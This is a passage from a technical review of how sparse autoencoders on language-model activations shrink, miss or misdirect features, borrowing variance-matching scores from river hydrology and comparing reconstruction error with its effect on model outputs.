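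An intervention by Minder and colleagues supported the test. They added groups of chat latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and used KL divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific by vector length reduced the divergence on early response tokens by 50%, against 6% for the other half. For the L1 crosscoder, vector length did not identify the useful half, but latent scaling did, and that half performed almost as well as the best BatchTopK latents.

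The two crosscoders captured the difference between the models about equally well when all their latents were used. The penalty had mainly made it harder to tell which latents accounted for the difference, and an overall reconstruction score could easily have failed to show this.

### Shrinking and vanishing without a penalty

Features can also come out too weak when the loss has no L1 penalty. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study a simplified SAE that has no biases, uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder, and is trained only on squared error. They assume that features that share dimensions point in opposite directions or towards the corners of a regular polygon. They prove that, under this assumption, an SAE whose latents exactly match the true feature directions minimises the loss, but its latent activations can still be wrong.

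One of their examples has three features in two dimensions. The feature with strength 0.5 has a dimension to itself, while the features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions along the other. The opposing pair nearly cancels, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE's latents for the three features output 0.5, 0.2 and 0 respectively. The strongest feature has lost 80% of its strength and looks weaker than the first, and the third is missing from the output.

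In the other example, three directions at 120° to each other have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the latents output 0.3, 0 and 0. Cui and colleagues conclude that features shrink more when they interfere with more of the others. The problem goes away only when features are so rare that almost no activation contains two of them.

The formula for γ gives exactly 1 for both of these activations. In the opposing-pair example, the reconstruction is perfect, so there is no error to split. In the 120° example, the SAE leaves a quarter of the activation's squared length unexplained, but the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, so rescaling can't reduce it. A per-token refit also changes nothing, because 0.3 is already the best strength for the only active latent.

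In the 120° example, strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but this would require switching on the second latent. Even these strengths are each 0.3 below the true ones. The three directions add up to zero, so subtracting the same amount from every feature's strength leaves the activation unchanged.

Cancellation between opposing features differs from suppression by a penalty because the activation itself doesn't contain enough information to recover the features' strengths. The model's later layers also receive only the remainder. A sparse code will tend to use one feature at 0.2 rather than two at 1.0 and 0.8. It is debatable whether this is a mistake by the SAE, but anyone who reads its latents as the strengths of the original features will be misled.

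### Feature starvation

The extreme case of uneven shrinkage is a latent that never activates. Chaudhry and colleagues call this feature starvation and trace it to dictionaries whose directions overlap heavily. With such a dictionary, a small change in the activation can cause a large jump in the best L1-penalised code. A one-layer encoder can't reproduce these jumps, and training switches some latents off. A ReLU latent that outputs zero on every token gets no gradient from the training loss, so it usually stays at zero.

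None of the three corrections can reactivate a starved latent, because scaling zero gives zero and a refit adjusts only latents that are already active. The latent's missing contribution appears as directional error unless other latents reconstruct the same part of the activation.

The ratio of L1 norms that Chaudhry and colleagues use to measure shrinkage can't detect starvation either. On their artificial data it was 0.996 for TopK SAEs with an L0 of 16, although 97.7% of the latents were dead. On Pythia-70m with an L0 of about 128, the two measures even ranked the designs in opposite orders:

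| | Shrinkage ratio | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.954 | 12.0% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues' design | 0.876 | 3.1% |

Chaudhry and colleagues trained these TopK SAEs without the extra loss term that revives dead latents, so the comparison makes TopK look worse than it does in normal use. With that term and matching initial encoder and decoder weights, only 7% of the latents were dead in Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents.

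The new design also penalizes latents unevenly. It tracks each latent's average activation and compares it with a reference, the mean for the most active 5% of latents. A latent at the reference level gets a weight of 1, and less active latents get a heavier penalty, up to a weight of 10. With the paper's exponent for Llama 3.1 8B, a latent reaches that maximum when its average is a hundredth of the reference. The average includes tokens where the latent is inactive, so a rare feature gets a heavy penalty even if it is strong whenever it appears. For a given base penalty, a latent with the maximum weight loses ten times as much activation as one at the reference level. A single γ would mostly reflect the common, strong latents, so it could show almost none of this difference.

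## Scale mismatch and whether to match the variance

Even with γ = 1, an imperfect SAE's reconstructions vary less than the activations. Hydrologists noticed the same thing in river models, and some changed their score to favor simulations that vary as much as the real river. Matching the variance increases the squared error, so whether to do it depends on what the output is for.

### Why squared error favours too little variability

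In Murphy's split, only the conditional bias, (ρ − α)², depends on α. For a fixed ρ below 1, squared error is therefore lowest at α = ρ, where the output varies less than the input.

Matching the variance can increase the squared error, as an invented example shows. Suppose an activation has one coordinate, which is +1 on half of the tokens and −1 on the other half, and an SAE gets the sign right on 95% of the tokens in each half. If it outputs +1 and −1, then α = 1 and ρ = 0.9. Each wrong sign adds a squared error of 4, so the average error is 0.05 × 4 = 0.20. If it outputs +0.9 and −0.9 instead, each correct sign adds 0.1² = 0.01, but each wrong sign adds only 1.9² = 3.61. The average falls to 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 3.61 = 0.19.

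Over the tokens where the output is 0.9, the activation also averages 0.9, so the smaller outputs are right on average in that sense. But over the tokens where the activation is 1, the output averages only 0.81, or ρ².

Gupta and colleagues point out that hydrologists may care about either average. The average observed flow for a given simulated flow suits forecasts under ordinary conditions. The average simulated flow for a given observed flow matters for floods, because it shows whether the model produces a flood when one occurs. They tuned a model of Austria's Pitten River on Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency and fitted a regression line in each direction. The slope was 0.96 for predicting observed flow from simulated flow, but only 0.77 for predicting simulated flow from observed flow, so the model underestimated the peaks. Raising α to 1 makes both slopes equal to ρ, which leaves the simulated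 peaks too low on average, but by less.

### Kling–Gupta efficiency and the Austrian basins

The Kling–Gupta efficiency measures how far a simulation is from having the right correlation, variability and mean:

KGE = 1 − √((ρ − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²)

Here β is the mean simulated flow divided by the mean observed flow. All three quantities are 1 for a perfect simulation. Unlike in squared error, the term that contains α doesn't contain ρ, so the best α is 1 whatever ρ is. If α and β are both 1, the score equals ρ.

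Gupta and colleagues compared the two scores on the 49 Austrian basins from the first section. They tuned six parameters of the rainfall–runoff model on five years of daily flows from each basin, once for each score.

| In the calibration years | Tuned on Nash–Sutcliffe | Tuned on Kling–Gupta |
|---|---|---|
| Basins with variability within 10% of observed | 18% | 100% |
| Basins with mean flow within 10% of observed | 84% | 100% |

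The correlations were almost the same either way, and tuning on Kling–Gupta efficiency lowered the Nash–Sutcliffe score only slightly. The parameters often changed little, and in 14 basins none of the six moved by more than 10% of its allowed range. The main change was faster drainage from the model's water stores, which made the simulated rivers rise and fall more sharply.

In the three later test years, models tuned on Kling–Gupta efficiency still had about the right variability at the median, unlike those tuned on Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, although individual basins were more scattered.

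In a few basins, the correlation, the variability and the mean all improved while the Nash–Sutcliffe score got worse. The Glan River is one of them. The last two rows of this table apply Murphy's split to the published figures:

| Glan River | Tuned on Nash–Sutcliffe | Tuned on Kling–Gupta |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation ρ | 0.888 | 0.889 |
| Scale ratio α | 0.912 | 1.002 |
| Ratio of means β | 1.028 | 1.007 |
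| Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency | 0.786 | 0.776 |
| Directional error, 1 − ρ² | 0.211 | 0.210 |
| Conditional bias, (ρ − α)² | 0.001 | 0.013 |

Murphy's split explains this case, which Gupta and colleagues call paradoxical. The directional error fell by about 0.001, but the conditional bias rose by 0.012 because α moved away from ρ as it approached 1.

### What happens in linear regression

Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Kling-Gupta linear regression*, worked out exactly how a change of score affects linear models, which is hard to do for river models because they are more complicated. Ordinary least squares minimises squared error and gives predictions with α = ρ. They proved that maximising Kling–Gupta efficiency instead multiplies the coefficients by 1/ρ and changes the intercept to keep the mean correct, so the predictions have the same variance as the data.

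Matching the variance leaves the correlation unchanged but lowers the Nash–Sutcliffe score from ρ² to 2ρ − 1, which is negative when ρ is below 0.5. No linear model can both match the variance and maximise the Nash–Sutcliffe score unless its predictions are perfect.

In one simulation, they generated a million data points in which the outcome was 0.6 times a predictor, plus a constant and enough noise to lower the correlation to about 0.29. Least squares recovers a slope close to 0.6. The Kling–Gupta slope is inflated to about 2.1 because the predictions have to match the outcome's full variance, including the part that came from noise. By their formulas, the Nash–Sutcliffe score is about 0.08 for least squares and about −0.43 for Kling–Gupta.

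If the predictor is unrelated to the outcome, least squares predicts the mean every time. The Kling–Gupta version still has to match the outcome's full variance, and positive and negative slopes of the right size score equally well.

Tyralis and Papacharalampous also forecast daily flow in ten French rivers from the flow on the previous day or two. In the years used for fitting, Kling–Gupta regression had the higher Kling–Gupta score and least squares the higher Nash–Sutcliffe score in every river. The differences in score were smaller where the forecasts were nearly perfect.

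They leave the extension to nonlinear models open, but a simple argument covers any model that can freely rescale its output and correct its mean. Rescaling by a positive number doesn't change ρ, so such a model can set α to the value that maximises the score. The best Nash–Sutcliffe score it can then reach is ρ², and the best Kling–Gupta score is ρ. Both are highest when ρ is as high as possible, so the same model maximises both scores, apart from a factor of 1/ρ in the scale of its output.

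A TopK SAE can rescale its output in this way, so training it with the same k on a version of Kling–Gupta efficiency that pools all coordinates should give larger reconstructions but not better directions. This holds for the best possible solution under each score, but real training runs could still converge to different solutions.

### Objections to Kling–Gupta efficiency

Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Technical note*, showed that a model which always predicts the mean has a Kling–Gupta efficiency of about −0.41, whereas its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency is 0. This prediction has β = 1 and α = 0. Its correlation is undefined, but they set it to 0 because the prediction doesn't follow the flow, which gives a score of 1 − √2. They list several studies that had treated a Kling–Gupta efficiency of 0 as the threshold between good and bad models.

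Their remedy is to choose a benchmark explicitly and, if useful, to rescale the score so that the benchmark gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1. The rescaled score shows whether a model beats the benchmark, but does not show how much room for improvement there was.

The Kling–Gupta and Nash–Sutcliffe scores can disagree even when both are benchmarked against predicting the constant mean. Random numbers with the right mean and variance, but no relation to the river, have ρ = 0 and α = β = 1. Their Kling–Gupta efficiency is 0, above the constant mean's −0.41, but their Nash–Sutcliffe score is −1, below the constant mean's 0. A Kling–Gupta score above −0.41 therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller squared error than predicting the mean.

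Errors can also cancel. Cinkus, Mazzilli and colleagues, in *When best is the enemy of good*, describe counterbalancing errors as inherent to Kling–Gupta efficiency and its variants. As an invented example, take observed flows of 1, 5, 1 and 5:

| Simulated flows | ρ | α | β | KGE | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 5.5, 1, 5 | 0.992 | 1.008 | 1.083 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 1.5, 5.5, 0.5, 4.5 | 0.970 | 1.031 | 1.000 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

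The first simulation is 0.5 too high on two days and correct on the others. The second has the same errors and is also 0.5 too low on the remaining days. These extra errors bring its mean to the right value, and its Kling–Gupta score goes up. Extra errors can't reduce the total squared error, because an error on a previously correct day always adds to it. But the mean term b² can fall to zero through the same cancellation, so b = 0 is weak evidence that an SAE has the right mean on any particular kind of text.

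Another objection is that weighting the three terms equally is arbitrary. Gupta and colleagues allow for this with a version in which the user multiplies each term by a chosen factor before squaring it. The choice of weights can change the score greatly. In one example, Knoben and colleagues added 0.7 mm a day to the observed flow of a river that is usually low but has sharp peaks, which nearly doubled the mean flow. The Kling–Gupta score was 0.03 with equal weights and 0.81 when variability had five times the weight of the other terms.

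Even the 0.81 depends on how the weights are scaled. The simulation's only error is in the mean, so a larger weight on variability in the weighted formula from 2009 would not change the score. The score becomes 0.81 if all three weights are divided by five, which leaves variability with a weight of 1 and reduces the penalty for the error in the mean.

Knoben and colleagues want modellers to choose weights that suit their purpose, because an extra 0.7 mm a day hardly matters to someone studying floods but matters a great deal to someone planning a water supply. Gupta and colleagues had already written that they used the score only to illustrate the problems with squared error, and that many other criteria would also be sensible.

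The last objection matters most for SAEs. The ratio β is undefined when the observed mean is zero and unstable when it is close to zero. River flows rarely have a mean near zero, but a single coordinate of an activation easily could. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.01, and its reconstruction has a mean of 0.03. The error in the mean is trivial, but β is 3 and the Kling–Gupta score can't be higher than −1. If researchers subtract the mean activation before training, every coordinate has this problem. There is also no obvious way to divide one mean vector by another.

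An easy repair is to replace β − 1 with the mean offset b, which also works for whole vectors:

pooled KGE = 1 − √((ρ − 1)² + (α − 1)² + b²)

Gupta and colleagues chose β over b because it is easier to interpret for rivers. Replacing β with b brings back a weakness they wanted to avoid, because b divides the offset by the standard deviation. In two of the rivers that Knoben and colleagues examined, simulations with 39–40% too much water had nearly the same Kling–Gupta scores, 0.61 and 0.60, but their Nash–Sutcliffe scores were −0.95 in the steadier river and 0.96 in the more variable one. For activations, this is probably a smaller problem than using β, which may be undefined.

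### Should an SAE have α = 1?

With no mean offset, the unexplained fraction is 1 − ρ² at α = ρ and 2(1 − ρ) at α = 1. Matching the variance therefore increases it by (1 − ρ)².

| Correlation ρ | Unexplained at α = ρ | Unexplained at α = 1 | Multiplier needed, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 0.0200 | 1.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | 0.1000 | 1.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
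| 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Matching the variance adds negligible error when the SAE is accurate. At ρ = 0.5, it adds enough that the SAE does no better than predicting the mean.

If the reconstruction is meant as an estimate of the activation, α = ρ is the right scale. The missing variance belongs to what the SAE failed to capture, and scaling up the reconstruction doesn't recover it. With ρ = 0.9, raising α from 0.9 to 1 increases the reconstruction's component along the original activations from 81% to 90% of their size. It also increases the variance of the orthogonal component, which is pure error, from 15% to 19% of the activations' variance.

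When researchers replace an activation with its reconstruction inside a language model, the later layers may depend on the reconstruction's length. In the residual stream, each layer adds its output to a running vector. If that vector is too short, the same additions make up a larger share of the total. When the mean is correct, α = 1 gives the right average squared length, so it is a reasonable choice in this setting.

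α is a single number for all tokens, so setting it to 1 can leave some reconstructions much too long and others much too short. To give the later layers realistic inputs, one would have to match the length token by token.

None of this needs to affect training. A researcher can train on squared error, use the result as an estimate, and multiply the centred reconstruction by 1/α only when substituting it into the model. This rescaling is reversible. The researcher has to measure separately how much it helps the model's predictions.

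### Cosine-scored SAEs

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, go further and ask whether an encoder's scores should depend on the length of an activation at all. A standard encoder scores each latent by the dot product of the activation and the latent's encoder vector, which is the cosine of the angle between them multiplied by both their lengths. A long activation therefore gets high scores even when its direction fits poorly.

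In many language models, this length has little effect on the output because a step called RMSNorm divides the residual stream vector by its length before each layer processes it. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, swapping the directions of two tokens' activations at one layer changed the output 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

Their encoder replaces the dot product with:

score = eᵇ ‖x − x₀‖ᵃ cos θ + e

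In this formula only, a and b are numbers the SAE learns. The other terms come from the standard encoder. x₀ is the decoder bias, θ is the angle between x − x₀ and the latent's encoder direction, and the final e is the latent's encoder bias. The score is a dot product again, up to a constant multiplier, if a is 1, and length has no effect if a is 0.

The simplest version used only the cosine and the encoder bias, and it collapsed in a short run at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, explaining 0.9% of the variance with 97% of its latents dead. It failed because its latent activations were too small. A cosine can't exceed 1, so, leaving the encoder bias aside, neither can a latent activation. The SAE had 80 active latents per token on average, with directions of length one, so their sum could be at most about 80 long on average, while the activations at that layer had a length of about 407.

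The sum of eighty latents at full strength could reach a length of 80 only if they all pointed the same way. If they were at right angles to one another, the length would be about 9, which makes α roughly 0.02. Without a mean offset, R² equals α(2ρ − α), so an α of 0.02 limits R² to about 0.04 even if the directions are perfect. Naihin and Stambler explain the dead latents in a similar way. They say the error in overall size was so much larger than the errors in direction that most latents got almost no useful training signal.

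Adding one learned multiplier, the same for every token, raised the explained variance to 45%, but 76% of the latents still died. The multiplier can correct the average size but can't recover the differences in length between activations. The decoder needs that information, even if the language model's later layers mostly discard it. Training the exponent a as well solved the problem.

Their main comparison used layer 18, 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens. Probing accuracy is how well the best single latent predicts a labelled concept, such as a text's language, averaged over eight datasets.

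| Encoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dot product | 0.770 | 0.667 |
| Cosine, one shared exponent | 0.769 | 0.808 |
| Cosine, an exponent for each latent | 0.771 | 0.813 |
| Cosine only, length restored after decoding | 0.767 | 0.783 |

The shared exponent settled at about 0.26, so doubling an activation's length raises the score by only about 20% before the encoder bias is applied. The separate exponents averaged 0.08, and none exceeded 0.5. Naihin and Stambler conclude that training consistently makes the score depend more on direction than on length. This is plausible, but the exponents started at 0 and may not have finished rising. At layer 27, their average was about 0.01 after 5 million tokens, 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million.

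The gain in probing accuracy is hard to attribute to a better balance of errors between tokens. Squared error gives more weight to long activations, so Naihin and Stambler tried dividing each token's loss by its length, or by the square of its length, while keeping the standard encoder. In shorter runs, this moved probing accuracy from 0.530 to at most 0.536, while a cosine encoder reached 0.648. However, the gain was only 3.4 percentage points on Gemma 2 2B, reversed on a test of sentiment, and disappeared in the deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation.

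One of the paper's results about size is hard to interpret. On the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, the standard SAE's reconstructions were reportedly 9.5 times as long as the originals. A reconstruction that long has a squared error at least 72 times the squared length of the input, so if this ratio were typical of those tokens, the SAE could hardly explain 77% of the variance over all tokens. The two figures may come from different sets of tokens, for instance if only one includes the special tokens at the start of a text, which often have enormous activations. The paper also gives two different length ratios for the cosine encoders on the same tokens, 0.55 in one place and about 1 in another.

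The SAE in the last row of the table comes closest to testing a token-by-token size match. It chooses its latents by cosine alone, then rescales each decoded vector to the same length as the original, with both measured from the decoder bias. It explained 76.7% of the variance, against 77.0% for the standard SAE. Scaling up the standard SAE's output from α = ρ to α = 1 would have lowered its score to about 75.5%.

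The loss is probably smaller because the decoder receives the exact length of every activation, which a standard SAE has to convey through its latents. Supplying the length is an easy way to get a substitute activation of realistic size, but the latents alone no longer determine the reconstruction.

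## Directional error and its effect on the model

After the best shift and single rescaling, the fraction an SAE leaves unexplained is 1 − ρ². This is nearly all of the error in most recent SAEs. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on medical text and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs. For both, γ was close to 1, which suggests little conditional bias.

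### Where directional error comes from

The term collects several different faults, and ρ alone can't separate them:

- **Missing features.** The model represents something for which the SAE has no latent.
- **Inaccurate decoder directions.** If a latent's direction has a cosine of 0.95 with its feature's direction, about 10% of the feature's squared length (1 − 0.95²) stays unexplained even at the best strength.
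- **Wrong active latents.** The encoder leaves a useful latent off, or switches on one whose feature is absent.
- **Uneven suppression.** In the earlier two-feature example, both directions were perfect and the error left after rescaling still counted as directional.
- **Structure that no short sum of directions captures.** The activation may contain a dense component that spreads over many directions at once, or features that follow a curve.

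A curved feature illustrates the last fault. Suppose a feature moves evenly around a circle, and an SAE covers the circle with equally spaced directions but activates only the nearest one. On average, it misses about 5% of the feature's squared length with eight directions and about 1.3% with 16. If it activates the two nearest directions, it can reconstruct every point exactly. So a curve requires extra latents or adds error, but it doesn't by itself set a minimum error. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also makes this point.

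A dense component is harder to remove. Gao and colleagues found that their reconstruction errors fitted a power law in dictionary size plus a constant, and suspected that activations contain something like unstructured noise. Shi and colleagues report that a control on Gaussian noise gave an exponent of about −0.04, against −0.26 for GPT-2 small activations. If the constant is ignored, a dictionary ten times larger would cut the error by about 45% on the activations but only 9% on the noise.

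In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much a better encoder would reduce reconstruction error. They froze the dictionaries of Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search that chooses latents and their strengths separately for each token. With the same number of active latents, the unexplained fraction fell by only 3–5%. This is a lower limit on the encoder's share of the error, because a greedy search can miss the best combination. Still, the result suggests that poor choices of latents and uneven strengths together cause a small part of the error in these SAEs, and that most of it comes from the dictionary or from structure that a sparse sum doesn't represent well.

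### Changing the length and the direction separately

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, measured how errors of length and direction affect a model's output. Gurnee used SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 32 times as many latents as the stream has coordinates. Gurnee replaced the activation on every token of a 2-million-token sample, one layer at a time, and measured the KL divergence between the model's original next-token probabilities and the new ones.

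| Replacement for the activation | Length | Direction | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation, rescaled | SAE's | Original | Almost zero |
| SAE reconstruction | SAE's | SAE's | High |
| SAE reconstruction, rescaled | Original | SAE's | Slightly higher |
| Random point as far from the original as the reconstruction is | Varies | Random | 2.2–4.5 times lower than for the SAE |

Rescaling the original activation to the length of the SAE's reconstruction did almost no harm, so the damage from the reconstructions must have come from their direction. Length probably matters so little partly because GPT-2's LayerNorm discards most of the information about it.

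The third row is relevant to whether to match the variance when substituting reconstructions into a model. Gurnee went further than setting α to 1 and gave every token's reconstruction the same length as the original activation, but the model's output still got slightly worse. Gurnee attributes this to the larger squared error of the longer vectors. Matching the variance also increases the squared error, unless the reconstructions are much shorter than the length that would minimize it given their directions.

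Gurnee's test doesn't quite show that conditional bias is harmless, because it changed lengths measured from zero, while conditional bias concerns deviations from the mean activation. Suppose the mean has length 1 and a token's activation deviates from it by a vector of length 1 at right angles. The activation then points 45° away from the mean. Halving the deviation reduces the angle to about 27°, so shrinkage around a large mean changes the direction of the whole activation. A direct test would rescale only the deviation.

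Length also seems to matter more for attention outputs. When Gurnee repeated the tests on SAEs for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, the change in length accounted for a larger part of the damage, although this varied by layer. The model adds an attention layer's output to the residual stream without normalising it first, so halving the output's length halves its contribution. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' Pythia-2.8B results, L1 SAEs also had their lowest γ on attention outputs. Attention outputs are therefore probably the first place to look for effects of shrinkage on a model's behaviour.

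### Why rescaling each latent can still help

Gurnee's result is compatible with Wright and Sharkey's refit, in which one scale per latent clearly improved the model's predictions. Scaling a vector's latents by different amounts can change its direction, while changing the length of the whole vector does not.

In the two-feature example, the true activation points 11.3° away from the strong feature's direction. The suppressed reconstruction points only 6.2° away, because the weak latent has lost a larger share of its strength. Scaling the whole reconstruction can't close this gap of about 5°, but separate multipliers for the two latents can. One multiplier shared by all latents would also change the reconstruction's direction if the decoder bias x₀ isn't zero, because it scales the latents' contribution but not x₀.

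Suppression can therefore harm a model's predictions even when overall length hardly matters.

### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

Gurnee called SAE errors pathological because they changed the output much more than random errors of the same length. The average increase in next-token loss was also 2–4 times as large. The excess remained when Gurnee replaced only a single token's activation, so it wasn't caused only by errors accumulating across the text. The excess varied a lot between tokens. When Gurnee compared individual reconstructions at layer 6 with 500 random errors each, many were about as harmful as a typical random error and others were far worse. For attention outputs, the average ratio was only 0.9–1.7.

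The comparison depends on how the random errors are distributed. Gurnee used isotropic errors, which are equally likely to point in any direction, and listed this as one possible explanation for the result. If activations have 1,000 dimensions but use only 500, and the other 500 don't affect the model's output, an isotropic error would on average have half of its squared length in dimensions that have no effect. An SAE's error would stay mostly in the dimensions that activations use.

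KL divergence is zero at the original activation and can't be negative, so for small errors it grows with the square of the error's length, with a different weight for each direction. If the model uses half of the dimensions and is equally sensitive to each of them, an error confined to those dimensions causes twice the KL divergence of an isotropic error of the same length. Ratios of 2.2 and 4.5 would correspond to models that use 45% and 22% of the dimensions. Real sensitivities are uneven and real errors aren't always small, but unusual behavior by SAEs isn't needed to explain the ratios.

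In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested the model's sensitivity without SAEs. They moved activations from the early layers of GPT-2 small in various directions and measured the change in output. In their examples, the output hardly changed until the activation had turned by about 40°. Moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving towards a random one drawn with the same mean and covariance. They suggested that the model suppresses small amounts of noise spread over many features, but not a change concentrated in a few. If so, even an SAE with the right directions could make unusually harmful errors by setting a few feature strengths wrong.

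Lee and Heimersheim (2024) later undermined part of this result in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They noticed that moving from one activation towards another subtracts some of the original activation, and that this subtraction has a large effect of its own. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in the findings on sensitive directions.

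Lee and Heimersheim proposed two baselines that avoid the problem. The first is the difference between two real activations, neither of them the original, and the second is the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. They reran Gurnee's test on about 2 million tokens with errors of equal length. SAE errors again did much more damage than isotropic ones, but the damage from the new baselines was generally closer to that from SAE errors. At layer 6 the two were nearly equal for SAEs of different sparsities. Results at other layers varied considerably, and Lee's forum version of the paper lists the reason as an open question.

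Engels and colleagues slightly overstate both works when they summarise them as showing that the excess disappears with a better baseline. Heimersheim and Mendel didn't test SAE errors, and Lee and Heimersheim found agreement that depended on the layer. Still, the evidence no longer supports calling the errors pathological in general. The remaining, more modest criticism is that an SAE error at some layers does about as much harm as a difference of the same length between two unrelated activations. If training on squared error made SAEs keep what the model uses most and discard the rest, their errors should do less harm than that.

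### Equal errors with unequal effects

Directional error weights every direction by its variance, but the model may be sensitive to different directions. For a small error δ, the change in next-token loss is roughly g · δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. While this approximation holds, an error at right angles to g has almost no effect on the loss, whatever its length.

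Shi and colleagues describe two experiments in which variance was a poor guide to importance. Braun and colleagues (2024) found a site where the direction with the most variance had no measurable function after the first token of a text. A standard SAE used 593 latents on that direction, while an end-to-end SAE, which is trained to preserve the model's output, used two. In a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, each concept had a vector, and a small component of it, about 6–7% of the variance, came from directions that strongly affect the output. Swapping that component for another concept's put the second concept among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest of the vector was swapped instead.

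According to Lee and Heimersheim, end-to-end SAEs generally have a large squared error but a low KL divergence. When they lengthened these SAEs' errors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. In the forum version, Lee suspects that these SAEs lower the divergence by using directions outside the usual range of activations. If so, an SAE can have a low KL divergence and still describe the activation poorly.

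*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, gives another example of a dominant direction inflating R². It compares TopK SAEs with eight active latents at middle layers of Pythia-70m and Pythia-410m. R² was 0.81 for the smaller model and 0.96 for the larger one. But the larger model's squared error per token was nearly four times as high, and substituting the reconstructions increased its loss by 77%, compared with 66% for the smaller model. Its R² was higher only because the variance in the denominator was 18 times as large.

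The comparison of losses is weaker than the comparison of errors because the confidence intervals overlap and each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens. In a follow-up with 32 active latents and 100 million tokens, loss increased less for the larger model (8%) than for the smaller one (10%). Undertraining therefore explains at least some of the original gap in losses, but the inflated R² doesn't depend on it.

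Reconstruction can also be uninformative when the SAEs all come from the same site. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests how well the separate effects of latents predict the effect of changing several together, using six SAEs on Gemma 3 1B. Across prompts, the unexplained fraction had correlations of only −0.11 to −0.01 with errors in the sign of the predicted effect. A score for how badly the separate effects add up had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with those errors. The test involves steering with latents rather than substituting the whole reconstruction, so the unexplained fraction may be useless for steering but informative for substitution.

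*ScopeSAE* (2026) interprets large errors more favourably. With 64 active latents, its SAE had a normalised squared error of 0.24, against 0.13 for TopK, and a KL divergence more than four times as high. Yet the model predicted the next token better with ScopeSAE's reconstructions than with the original activations. The paper attributes this to the SAE removing parts of the activation that are orthogonal to what helps prediction.

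That may account for the better loss, but the high KL divergence shows that the removed parts still affected the output. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct next token, so an error can leave it unchanged while rearranging the probabilities of all the others. Even an error that improves prediction changes the model's behaviour, so KL divergence is the more suitable test for someone who wants to explain what the original model does.

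### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues looked for structure in the errors themselves. They ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 tokens and collected the errors of publicly available SAEs. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the tokens and tested them on the rest. One regression predicted the squared length of the error from the original activation, and another predicted the whole error vector.

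The regressions explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length and, depending on the SAE, 15–72% of the variance in the error vector. The paper's abstract summarises these results as more than 90% of the error's norm and about half of the vector. Shi and colleagues caution that the vector figures are unweighted averages of R² across coordinates, so they aren't necessarily shares of the total squared error.

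The error's length could be so predictable because the error consists largely of features the SAE hasn't learned. Suppose the missing features point in perpendicular directions y₁, y₂ and so on, and each has a fixed strength sᵢ whenever it is present. The squared length of the error is then the sum of sᵢ² over the features present. A linear probe equal to the sum of all the sᵢyᵢ gives exactly this number, provided the learned features are perpendicular to the missing ones. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is only approximate. The length shows which tokens the SAE reconstructs badly, but not how to correct their reconstructions.

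The regression for the vector is more relevant to ρ because it divides the directional error in two. After removing any mean offset and dividing the centred reconstruction by γ, the remaining error is r = u − v/γ. The regression splits it into a linear part ℓ, which is the best linear prediction from the activation, and a nonlinear part n, which is whatever remains. Least squares leaves n uncorrelated with the activation and so also with ℓ, which means their squared lengths add up:

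1 − ρ² = avg ‖ℓ‖² / σ² + avg ‖n‖² / σ²

When γ is 1 and there is no mean offset, r is the SAE's error, and the split is the same one that Engels and colleagues make.

Some of the error is always linearly predictable from the activations. On average, a well-scaled but imperfect SAE outputs too little for a given activation, as in the earlier example where an activation of 1 produced an average output of 0.81. The missing share is 1 − ρ², so (1 − ρ²)u partially predicts the error. This prediction accounts for (1 − ρ²)² of the activations' variance, which is a fraction 1 − ρ² of the directional error. If an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, at least 30% of its squared error is therefore linearly predictable, whatever caused the error.

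This makes "about half" less surprising. It also helps explain why Engels and colleagues found the error vector less predictable for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. These SAEs reconstruct better, which lowers the minimum. Predictability above that minimum is more informative than total predictability.

They also checked whether the regression was just undoing shrinkage. If it were, the cosine between the predicted error and the activation would be near 1, but it was about 0.5. They mention that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. Most of this difference is probably not shrinkage either, because O'Neill and colleagues found γ close to 1 for these SAEs.

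### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

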